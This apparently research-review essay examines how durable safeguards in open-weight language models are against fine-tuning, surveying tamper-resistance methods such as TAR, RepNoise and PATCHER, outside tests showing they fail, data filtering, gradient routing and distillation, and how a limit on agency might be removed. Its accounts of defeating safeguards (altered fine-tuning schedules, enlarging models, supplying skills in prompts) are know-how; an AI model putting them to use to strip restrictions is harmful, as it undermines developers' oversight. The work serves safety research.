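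The experiments tested the direction of the effect, not the formula. In one set, the researchers saved models at successive stages of fine-tuning and trained each on another's outputs. Moving back to an earlier stage gave a lower loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were clear (0.159 against 0.202), but others were tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327).

In another set of experiments, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or cheerful text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the first training started out better but deteriorated faster. Larger models and those with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first. The largest had only 7 billion weights, and the second training directly opposed the first, so these results can't show that neutral fine-tuning would have the same effect.

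The choice of training examples matters as well as their number. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that some examples make a model revert to its behavior before safety training far more than others do, especially those whose target answers are furthest from what the safety-trained model would have predicted.

Elasticity and the wrapper account lead to different expectations about agency. If a model sprang back to its pretraining, as elasticity suggests, it would become a worse agent, because tool use comes largely from the smaller post-training dataset. On the wrapper account, a suppressed skill is easy to revive whichever stage of training it came from. The theorem prover's quick recovery fits the wrapper account better, though the records it was trained on demonstrated tool use directly. Two unlearning methods seemed to erase invented birthdays,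 which fits elasticity better because the model had learned them only in fine-tuning. Developers now do a great deal of agentic training, so any advantage elasticity might give to a limit on agency is probably shrinking.

### How durable could any restriction be?

However well a developer hides or removes an ability, a holder can ignore the restricted weights and get an equally useful model some other way. That puts a ceiling on the restoration cost R:

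R ≤ min(C_train, C_copy).

C_train is the cost of training an equivalent unrestricted model from scratch. C_copy is the cost of distillation, which means training an available model on the outputs of an unrestricted one, and it applies only if a good enough model exists to copy. Suppose training from scratch would cost $100 million and copying $1 million. Getting round any restriction would then cost at most $1 million, even if the restricted model's weights were impossible to alter. If an equally capable, unrestricted model is free to download, this maximum is close to zero. It also falls as training gets cheaper, so a restriction that is adequate at release may not be two years later.

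Below that ceiling, researchers have proved more about what cannot guarantee durability than about what can. Rosati and colleagues prove that even if a released model contains no information about the forbidden answers, restoring them need not take long. Their example is a model that outputs a·x when the right answer is x, where x is either +1 or −1. Released with a = 0, it always outputs zero, which reveals nothing about the answer, but one training step of size 1 sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct. The proof rules out a guarantee based on information alone, but leaves open whether unlearning slows particular attacks.

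Another approach is to make every training step ineffective. Training has to take smaller steps where the loss curves more sharply, and a safe step is about 1/L, where L is the sharpest curvature. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raised L by multiplying certain internal quantities, which left the model's outputs almost unchanged. With a large enough multiplier, ordinary fine-tuning on hazardous biology ruined the model instead of restoring the knowledge.

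The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by enlarging the model. Making the model k times larger reduces the multiplier to its kth root, so tripling the size cuts a multiplier of one million to 100. In a test on refusals with a model of 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many weights, and a multiplier of ten million took about ten times as many.

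This limit covers methods that work by slowing training down. It assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that its components respond smoothly to small changes. It applies to attackers who have full access to the weights but lack the budget to train from scratch or distil, so their budgets are below the ceiling. A developer would need a guarantee that every attack within such a budget takes some minimum number of steps, and neither paper proves this.

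### Is agency gated like a refusal?

The habit of stopping for approval probably works much like refusal. At each turn the model either asks or acts, and that choice shows in its first few tokens. A long task has many turns, so the habit has many chances to reappear after incomplete fine-tuning. But the choice may depend on the same part of the model at every turn. Joad and colleagues found that when the safety direction was removed, models still refused some requests beyond their abilities. Declining because it "cannot work alone" resembles that kind of refusal, so an altered model that complies with every harmful request might still decline to act alone until someone targeted that behavior too.

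The skill of carrying out long tasks is harder to classify, because it overlaps with the reading, planning and coding that the developer wants to keep. In the gate example, suppose 950 of the 1,000 stored answers also serve those purposes, so the developer can erase only the other 50 without damaging the product. Even if the erasure is perfect, relearning takes about 200 updates instead of 4,000. This suggests that training leaves more of agency intact behind a gate than it does of hazardous biology, where a developer can accept losing most of the underlying knowledge.

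The theorem prover partly supports this. Blending its weights with its parent's improved its tool use but made it worse at proofs. When Chung and colleagues restored tool use by fine-tuning, however, the model lost little of its mathematical ability, so it could have both skills at once.

The strongest objection is that agency may depend on many habits. An agent has to notice its errors, keep to a time limit, remember its goal and leave tools alone when it doesn't need them. Post-training may teach these habits separately, and the restored prover regained its tool calls without its former restraint. If training also suppresses each habit separately, whoever holds the weights will have to restore them one by one, and will need training tasks long enough to exercise them all.

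Researchers could test this with the methods they have used on refusals, by comparing a model's internal activity when it asks for approval with its activity when it goes ahead, across tasks such as coding, shopping and research. If one direction in that activity controlled the choice in all of them, a limit on disposition would be about as fragile as a refusal. If each task had its own direction, and blocking one left the others intact, the limit would be more durable, and restoring the model's agency would take more work the more tasks the holder of the weights cared about.

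## Can training make a restriction resist fine-tuning?

Training can make a restriction last longer, but so far not long enough to stop someone with modest resources. The main technique is to simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the model's weights until the restriction survives them. Restrictions trained this way can last several hundred optimiser steps, while ordinary ones often fail within a few dozen. However, in the widest independent test, no defence withstood a full-strength attack, and the best-known method made its model much worse at ordinary tasks. These results concern refusals, hazardous knowledge and, in the earliest experiment, a simple classification task, so they apply to limits on agency only by analogy.

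### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, began from the expectation that the weights of powerful models will sooner or later become public, through releases or leaks. They wanted the weights themselves to be a last line of defence. Their proposal, task blocking, is to train a model so that adapting it to a harmful task is no easier than starting from an untrained network, while the model stays useful for its intended tasks. They measure success by the advantage that the released model gives an attacker who has n training examples:

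advantage(n) = S(released model, n) − S(untrained model, n).

S is the best score the attacker can reach after trying many training settings. If the attacker gets 70% with the released model and 69% with an untrained one, the released model gives the attacker a one-point advantage. The block is complete if that advantage is zero or negative.

One method simulates the attacker during training. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several optimiser steps. An outer loop then changes the original weights so that the fine-tuned copy does badly at the harmful task while the original still does well at the desired one.

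The experiment used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. The researchers replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even an untrained model learned the blocked task from ten examples. They then tried to undo the block by fine-tuning, using 50 combinations of settings and up to 1,000 optimiser steps. Training that rehearsed attacks of only 16 steps left the attacker little better off than with an untrained model. An older method, which strips out information about gender without rehearsing an attack, made no visible difference once fine-tuning began.

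This standard would be very hard to meet for agency. Training from scratch is realistic for someone who wants to sort biographies, but not for someone who wants a coding agent. To give no advantage over an untrained network at agentic work, a model would have to lose nearly all its knowledge of language and code as soon as anyone began to fine-tune it. The developer also has to name the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. Henderson and colleagues warn against overconfidence, since attackers will learn to overcome some blocks.

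### How TAR rehearses an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Their method is TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Che and colleagues later found to resist fine-tuning only at a heavy cost to the model's conversation. The team used it mainly to protect the unlearning of hazardous knowledge and, in a smaller experiment, to protect refusals. It works like this:

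1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this means scrambling the model's internal activity when it reads text on the forbidden subject.
2. The training software copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It draws each attack at random from a prepared set.
3. It measures how much of the safeguard is left in the attacked copy, then changes the original weights in the direction that would have left more.
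4. In the same update, it corrects for any loss of ordinary ability.

The team ran this cycle 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. With one attack per cycle, the longer run would total 48,000 simulated steps, though the team also describes a shortcut for sampling attacks.

The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is a loss that is high when the attack has undone the safeguard. E averages over the set of attacks. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts, and for biology the team used 4 and 1. The retain term is

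L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖².

In the retain term, L_LM is the usual loss for predicting ordinary text. The other part penalises any difference between the model's internal activity on an ordinary text x and its activity on x before the hardening began. Without the retain term, the easiest solution would be to fill the weights with noise, which would stop anyone from fine-tuning the model back into a dangerous one but would also make it useless.

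Working out exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the end of a 64-step attack takes a great deal of computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift δ in the weights and takes the step

θ′ = θ − η[λ₁∇L_TR(θ + δ) + λ₂∇L_retain(θ)].

So the software computes the correction at the attacked weights but applies it to the original ones.

The earlier example of a skill f behind a gate g shows why this might work. Simulating an attack lets training weaken a skill that a closed gate would otherwise protect. Suppose ordinary training has closed the gate, so g = 0 and the output g·f is 0. The loss on the unwanted output, ½(g·f)², is then 0, and so is its slope with respect to f, which is g²f. Training therefore leaves the skill unchanged. If a simulated attack reopens the gate to 0.9375, with f = 1, the slope at the attacked weights is about 0.88, so a step of size 0.5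 cuts the skill from 1 to 0.56. Further rounds shrink it more.

The defence depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. Henderson and colleagues trained their model to maximise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was low afterwards, so the attack still succeeded. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which is highest when the copy treats all possible next tokens as equally likely. With this measure, training eventually thwarted the simulated attack from start to finish.

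### Hundreds of steps or thousands?

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the conference version a year later, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds". The table compares the biology experiments, in which the undefended model scored 70.5% on hazardous questions and 67.3% on general knowledge, compared with 25% for guessing.

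| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Hazardous knowledge after attack, on average | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge before any attack | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Even by the smaller claim, TAR was a big advance on ordinary unlearning. A model treated with RMU averaged 64.9% on hazardous knowledge after the attacks used in the 2025 version. But TAR's results varied widely around its average. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the score at 30% or less, while six raised it above 50%. The most effective raised it to 68%, almost as high as with no defence, and someone who holds the weights needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied when attackers trained small adapters or used step sizes unlike those in the rehearsals, and they expect developers can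 patch such gaps.

This protection came with a drop in general knowledge that averaged 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. TAR protected refusals less well. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

### Scrambling the model or making it break

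Some defences try to disrupt the internal representations that a harmful answer depends on, without simulating attacks during training. RepNoise (representation noising) trains a model so that harmful questions and answers produce something close to random noise at every layer. This is meant to leave little useful information for fine-tuning to build on. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), RepNoise's developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They also noted that sufficiently large weight updates could break the defence.

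Other defences aim to make an attack ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe one called SEAM. It looks at two slopes, that of the loss on harmful answers and that of the loss on ordinary text, and trains the model until they point in opposite directions. If s is the cosine of the angle between them, a small harmful step of size η changes the ordinary loss by about

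ΔL ≈ −η·s·‖∇L_harmful‖·‖∇L_ordinary‖.

With s = −0.8, η = 0.1 and both slopes of length 1, the ordinary loss rises by 0.08. An attacker who keeps fine-tuning should end up with a model that answers harmful requests but no longer answers them well. But the formula holds only near the released weights, and fine-tuning can move the model to a region where the two slopes no longer conflict.

### What happened when others tested the defences

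Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR on the developers' released models, mostly using attacks that the developers claimed the defences could withstand. The defences failed after very small changes to the attacks. For RepNoise, the researchers reran the original attack five times with the training examples in random order, which the original code had not allowed. In two of the settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

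For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original paper, five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two failed completely and that the third brought the hazardous-biology score back to about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the new runs, but the highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60%. An attack that works one time in three has an 87% chance of working at least once in five attempts, so a single run is weak evidence about security.

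The researchers also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients, and the resulting updates seem to have wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Tamirisa and colleagues chose the entropy measure partly to avoid a defence that works only in those first steps, but the released model still relied on such a defence to some extent. A slightly different fine-tuning schedule mostly prevented the initial damage, and the attack then succeeded consistently.

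Even the question format affected the result. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous biology in the standard test format, but more than 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers. TAR's developers traced the problem to biology texts accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The corrected model they released no longer had this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish.

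The corrected model had lost much more than the drop in general knowledge suggests.

| Test | Undefended | With TAR, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The model could still pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions fairly often, but it could hardly work through a problem. It had also become more willing to help with harmful requests on subjects other than the one it had unlearned, so protecting one restriction had weakened another.

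TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, tested attacks more systematically than these case studies. The team subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, to nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal activity as it ran. The team tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, making 7,560 trials in all. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores when answers to harmful requests were more compliant, specific and convincing. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74.

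Each altered model also had to stay within the benchmark's 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro performance. Without that limit, the search lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%, which left the model too damaged to be of much use.

TAR did best of the five defences, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Wrongly formatted answers account for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest. The 10% limit is relative to each model's starting score, so altered versions of the undefended model had to stay above roughly 0.40, while those of the TAR model needed only 0.16. Part of TAR's apparent protection may therefore come from a weaker model giving poorer answers. The restoration cost has the same loophole, because it also compares the restored model with the restricted one.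 On either measure, a developer could make a restriction look durable by releasing a model that is bad at everything.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four of the defences barely changed average harmfulness on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more. TAR, the seventh, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

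The defences worked better against a weakened attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, the harmfulness score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full attack, the same defences left scores of at least 0.82. The weakened attack resembles a company training on data with a few bad examples more than it resembles a determined attacker, so these defences could still keep such a company from making its model harmful by accident.

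Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of the whole field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best resistance confirmed by other teams' attacks is only around several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues suggest this may be partly because each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and that training against more varied attacks might generalise better. They also say that training applied after pretraining may have basic limits. Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* report that models hardened against fine-tuning also fail under interventions that involve no training.

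The number of steps before a restriction fails is a crude measure, because two restrictions that fail at step 300 may have weakened at very different speeds before then. Dahlgren and Muhamed propose the tamper resistance integral, a score that covers the whole fine-tuning run. It would show whether a defence delays the attacker throughout or holds at first and then fails suddenly.

### Stronger rehearsals in 2026

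The most promising newer result comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June. Its method, PATCHER, also rehearses attacks, but reuses each one. TAR computes a fresh attack for every update of the original weights, which becomes very expensive if the attack is long. PATCHER runs one long attack, records the total shift δ in the weights, and trains against that same shift for many updates. It minimises

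α·L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L_safe(θ),

where L_safe is low when the model gives safe answers. The α term covers the model after an attack and the other term covers the model as released. The paper's mathematical argument is that a rehearsal gives better guidance the closer its length comes to that of the real attack, and that reusing δ for a limited time adds only a small error. The argument assumes that the attacker uses the same data as the rehearsal.

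The main experiments test refusals in a model with 1.5 billion weights. This table shows what share of harmful requests from one benchmark, AdvBench, succeeded after full fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

| Attacker's dataset | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

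The abstract's reductions of 53 to 68% compared with the next-best method all come from attacks with the BeaverTails data. Switching to Toxic-DPO removed most of the benefit, leaving PATCHER hardly better than ordinary safety training on this benchmark. PATCHER's developers ran these tests, and RepNoise and TAR also looked strong until other people varied the attacks. Still, PATCHER did better than every rival in all nine combinations of dataset and benchmark, so longer rehearsals probably do help.

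The basic difficulty remained in November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal as safeguards so hard to remove that the effort is closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. It also discusses research on mathematically verifiable security boundaries, but notes that nobody has demonstrated these on a frontier-scale model.

### Is a small barrier worth having?

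Critics think the gains are too small to matter. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars, and they doubt whether anyone can build in enough resistance to hinder misuse. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risks, estimates that undoing data filtering cost about $200 on a model with 7 billion weights. Filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data, is the most durable safeguard the essay considers.

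The essay then asks how expensive a safeguard must be to break today if it is to stay beyond an attacker's budget B for t years. If costs fall by a factor r each year, the answer is

C = B·rᵗ.

At the essay's slower rate of 1.4 a year, which reflects better hardware alone, $10,000 would pay for as much training in three years as about $27,000 does today. At its faster rate of 4.2, which adds better algorithms, the equivalent is about $740,000. The faster rate probably overstates how quickly an attack on released weights gets cheaper, because the algorithmic part measures the falling cost of training an equally good model from scratch. But that cost also limits how much protection any restriction can give, so someone who holds the weights benefits from both trends.

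Larger models might be harder to restore. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, $200 at 7 billion weights would become $20,000 at 700 billion. The essay reports finding no published measurements of how resistance grows with size, and it gives reasons to doubt that larger models resist better, including that they learn from fewer examples. Hossain and colleagues' preliminary tests of two larger models without added defences support this doubt. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 for harmfulness and one with 70 billion scored 0.93, both higher than their smaller relatives.

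Defenders of this research don't claim that its methods will stop everyone. Henderson and colleagues want to increase the computing power, data and talent that misuse requires, and see task blocking as one layer of defence among several. Qi and colleagues criticise such methods but accept that they may still make attacks harder in some cases. They compare a well-specified defence to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defence tested against a specific level of attack would be more useful than one described only as durable.

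The comparison also shows where the defenders' case is weakest. A fifteen-minute delay helps when an alarm has gone off and guards are on their way, but somebody with a private copy of the weights can keep trying for months. The need for skill may not hold them up for long either because, according to the essay, AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. And once one holder of an openly released model succeeds and shares the result, nobody else has to pay to repeat the work. A barrier of a few thousand dollars would help most against criminals who break into a hosting company looking for something to sell, since they may not think the work worthwhile.

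### Hardening a limit on agency

TAR, RepNoise, SEAM and PATCHER protect refusals or the removal of hazardous knowledge, and none of the tests described here measured whether a defence could keep a model from working as an agent. TamperBench's results probably apply to limits on disposition, such as a habit of stopping for approval, because such a habit works much like a refusal. If so, hardening would protect the habit from accidental damage but not from someone who has the weights and sets out to remove it.

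Predictions about skill are less certain. The theorem-proving model regained its use of tools in about 50 optimiser steps. A defence that held for 300 steps would have defeated that run, but training past 300 would have taken little more compute. Harder agentic skills may require reinforcement learning or training on long records of work. Each step would then take much more compute, so the same number of steps could be a bigger obstacle. However, the developer would also have to rehearse such attacks repeatedly. TAR was rehearsed and tested only against supervised fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether it would resist reinforcement learning.

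Damage to ordinary abilities is a more serious problem. TAR's retain term is meant to keep the model's internal activity the same on ordinary text, while its tamper-resistance term is meant to leave nothing that would help an attacker restore the restricted ability. These aims conflict mostly over related science when the restriction is on biology, but with a restriction on agency they would conflict over planning, coding and following instructions. Qi and colleagues found that hardening a restriction on biology caused a collapse in mathematics and programming, even though biology overlaps far less with those skills than agency does.

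A holder may not need to restore the skill in the weights. The November framework notes that even successful unlearning may not be enough for models that learn well from their prompts, because a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A holder could supply a missing skill the same way, with tool descriptions and worked examples, and resistance to fine-tuning would not prevent this.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) proposes a defence whose aim fits agency better. According to the paper, existing defences mostly preserve refusals or safety in general. It examines whether a released model can resist learning one chosen capability later, from clean data the developer has never seen, while remaining useful for normal work. Records of an agent booking flights or repairing software are clean in this sense, so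 a defence that reacts only to harmful text would ignore them. But they also resemble the data honest customers use to adapt a model to their own work. A defence strong enough to block the first kind of training could easily block the second, so a developer would have to decide how much ordinary customisation to give up.

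## Does it last longer if the ability is never learned?

Teaching a model hazardous knowledge that it never learned takes far more fine-tuning than reviving knowledge that later training suppressed. In the largest experiment of this kind, models trained on almost no text about dangerous biology resisted 10,000 optimiser steps of fine-tuning, whereas outside tests of hardened models have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. But the experiments described here removed scientific subjects, languages and arithmetic, not agency. Agency would be harder to leave out, because ordinary writing is full of people pursuing goals. The material for teaching whatever was left out is also easy to get.

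### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with hazardous biology filtered out. They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A word search then checked every document in the training data and kept the roughly 92% that contained too few of these terms to raise suspicion. A small classifier estimated how likely each of the others was to be hazardous and rejected those above a set threshold. The team trained this classifier on about 198,000 documents, including harmless biology so that it would learn to distinguish it from the hazardous kind. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the models.

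Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and threw out every document the word search had flagged. That removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, against 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on common sense, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology.

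O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous documents for two passes, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. They ran the attack twice with full fine-tuning and twice with adapters. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, which had no suppressed ability to restore.

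Even so, each attack took only 17 hours on two processors, which costs about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real obstacle, since collecting good texts on a dangerous subject could require experts and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The team tested whether supplying the knowledge in the prompt would get round the filter. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract in the prompt, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team also tried teaching models false biology, but this gave no clear extra protection and often raised their scores.

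These models were weak even for their size and weren't trained as chatbots or agents. The experiment is strong evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but it doesn't show how a modern assistant missing the same facts would behave.

### Why halving the data did so little

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Its closed model o4-mini, which is about as good at general science and mathematics, was trained without this cut. OpenAI expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but after it trained both models in the same way to stop refusing, they scored about the same.

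The most likely explanation is that half a dataset still contains most of the information in the whole. If 40 documents explain the same fact and a developer keeps each with a probability of one half, the chance of losing all 40 is about one in a trillion. A filter with an independent 98% chance of catching each one will remove all 40 about 45% of the time, and will otherwise usually miss just one or two. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only if more than half of what it flags is harmless. Removing so much harmless text probably helped the filtering succeed, because a model might have pieced the dangerous parts together from some of it.

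Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, ran a controlled test that resembles OpenAI's case. They tried to filter specialised subjects out of a model's training data with only half of it labelled, so the filter missed about half of the target texts. The model still learned as much about those subjects as an unfiltered model learns in 85% of its training.

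The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also loose, because they are different models and some other difference in their training could have hidden a modest effect. Several of OpenAI's tests require a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which takes general scientific reasoning as well as specialised facts. OpenAI concludes, with mild optimism, that someone who holds the weights might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology texts, but if so, that is because the model already has most of that knowledge.

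### Confining an ability to a removable part

Filtering throws away useful text and depends on accurate labels. An alternative is to let the model learn the unwanted material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as gradient routing, and Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version. They divide the weights into a removable part F and a main part M, and treat each training text according to its label:

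- On unwanted text, the whole model makes its prediction, but the software sets the correction for M to zero, so only F learns.
- On text known to be harmless, the software switches F off, so M learns to work without it.
- On unlabelled text, both parts learn as usual.

After training, the developer sets every weight in F to zero. Once F has come to handle a subject during training, even unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change F, which limits the harm they do.

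Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology from it. They then fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| How the team removed biology | Tokens of biology needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
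| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Gradient routing, stricter version | 92 million |

Shilov and colleagues found that the effects of their method lasted as long as those of the broadest filter, and the model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. But it needed about 6% more computation to learn everything else equally well.

Roland and colleagues went further and gave each subject its own module. A layer's output is

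h′ = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h),

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the main module and is always on, and each of the others handles one restricted subject. Setting m₂ to 0 removes that subject, and setting it to 1 brings it back. One training run on a model with 800 million weights produced close equivalents of five separately filtered models, at a fifth of the computing. When half the data had no labels, the model with its modules removed knew as much about the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

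The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. Lisp is the closest to agency, because it is a skill and the main module still learned other programming languages. Among models of up to 5 billion weights, removal worked better in larger ones. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to bring back part of the ability, as it would with filtering. They also warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

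A developer can delete the modules before releasing the weights openly. But a developer who keeps them for trusted customers has the complete model on its servers, and a thief who copies it can switch on every module without any fine-tuning.

Most agentic skill comes from post-training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) extends the method to that stage, using reinforcement learning with two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When the software detects unintended behaviour in an attempt, it blocks the update to the first adapter and doubles the update to the second, so that the total update stays about the same size. A developer could try this with agency by routing whatever the model learns from long autonomous tasks into the second adapter. Leaving those tasks out would be easier, but routing would make sense if the developer also wanted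 to sell the agentic version, or hoped that the adapter would absorb agency learned from other tasks.

### Copying the answers into a fresh network

A developer that has already trained an unrestricted model can still get some of the benefit of starting again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two matched almost perfectly in both languages. Fine-tuning on Korean still restored the bilingual model's Korean much faster than it taught Korean to the English-only model. A fresh network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model still had the skill in its weights, but the fresh network could not pick it up from outputs that showed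 no trace of it.

In practice a developer has no perfect teacher, so the team used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Students trained from scratch on these models' outputs were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some were nearly as hard to retrain as models trained on filtered data. This held for a language and also for a skill, where the team removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The result depended on the teacher, though. One unlearning method produced a teacher that got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. Another method's teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was easier to retrain.

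Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Each weight θ becomes

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how far to move towards a fresh start. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of −0.2, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.188. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one's outputs until it performs nearly as well on the wanted material. More damage made the removal more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing.

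The method did less well on a real model. With Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, it slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered general knowledge by almost 5%, and rival methods involved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect their repair phase was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

For agency, finding a suitable teacher model would be the hard part, because a student model learns whatever its teacher displays. If the teacher declines to act alone but still writes plans, fixes code and explains its errors, the student will learn those skills and lack little except the willingness to act alone.

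### Could a filter find agency?

Agency has no keywords like "pathogen" that a filter could search for. In a detective novel, someone forms a plan and revises it when a witness lies. In a public bug report, a programmer tries a fix, reads the error message and tries another, which is almost exactly what an agent does in its scaffold. If Andreas is right, a model learns something about goals just by predicting such text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that people are agents, so a model that learns to imitate people learns to imitate agents, including goals that nobody states in the prompt. Removing all such text would leave very little from which to learn language or programming.

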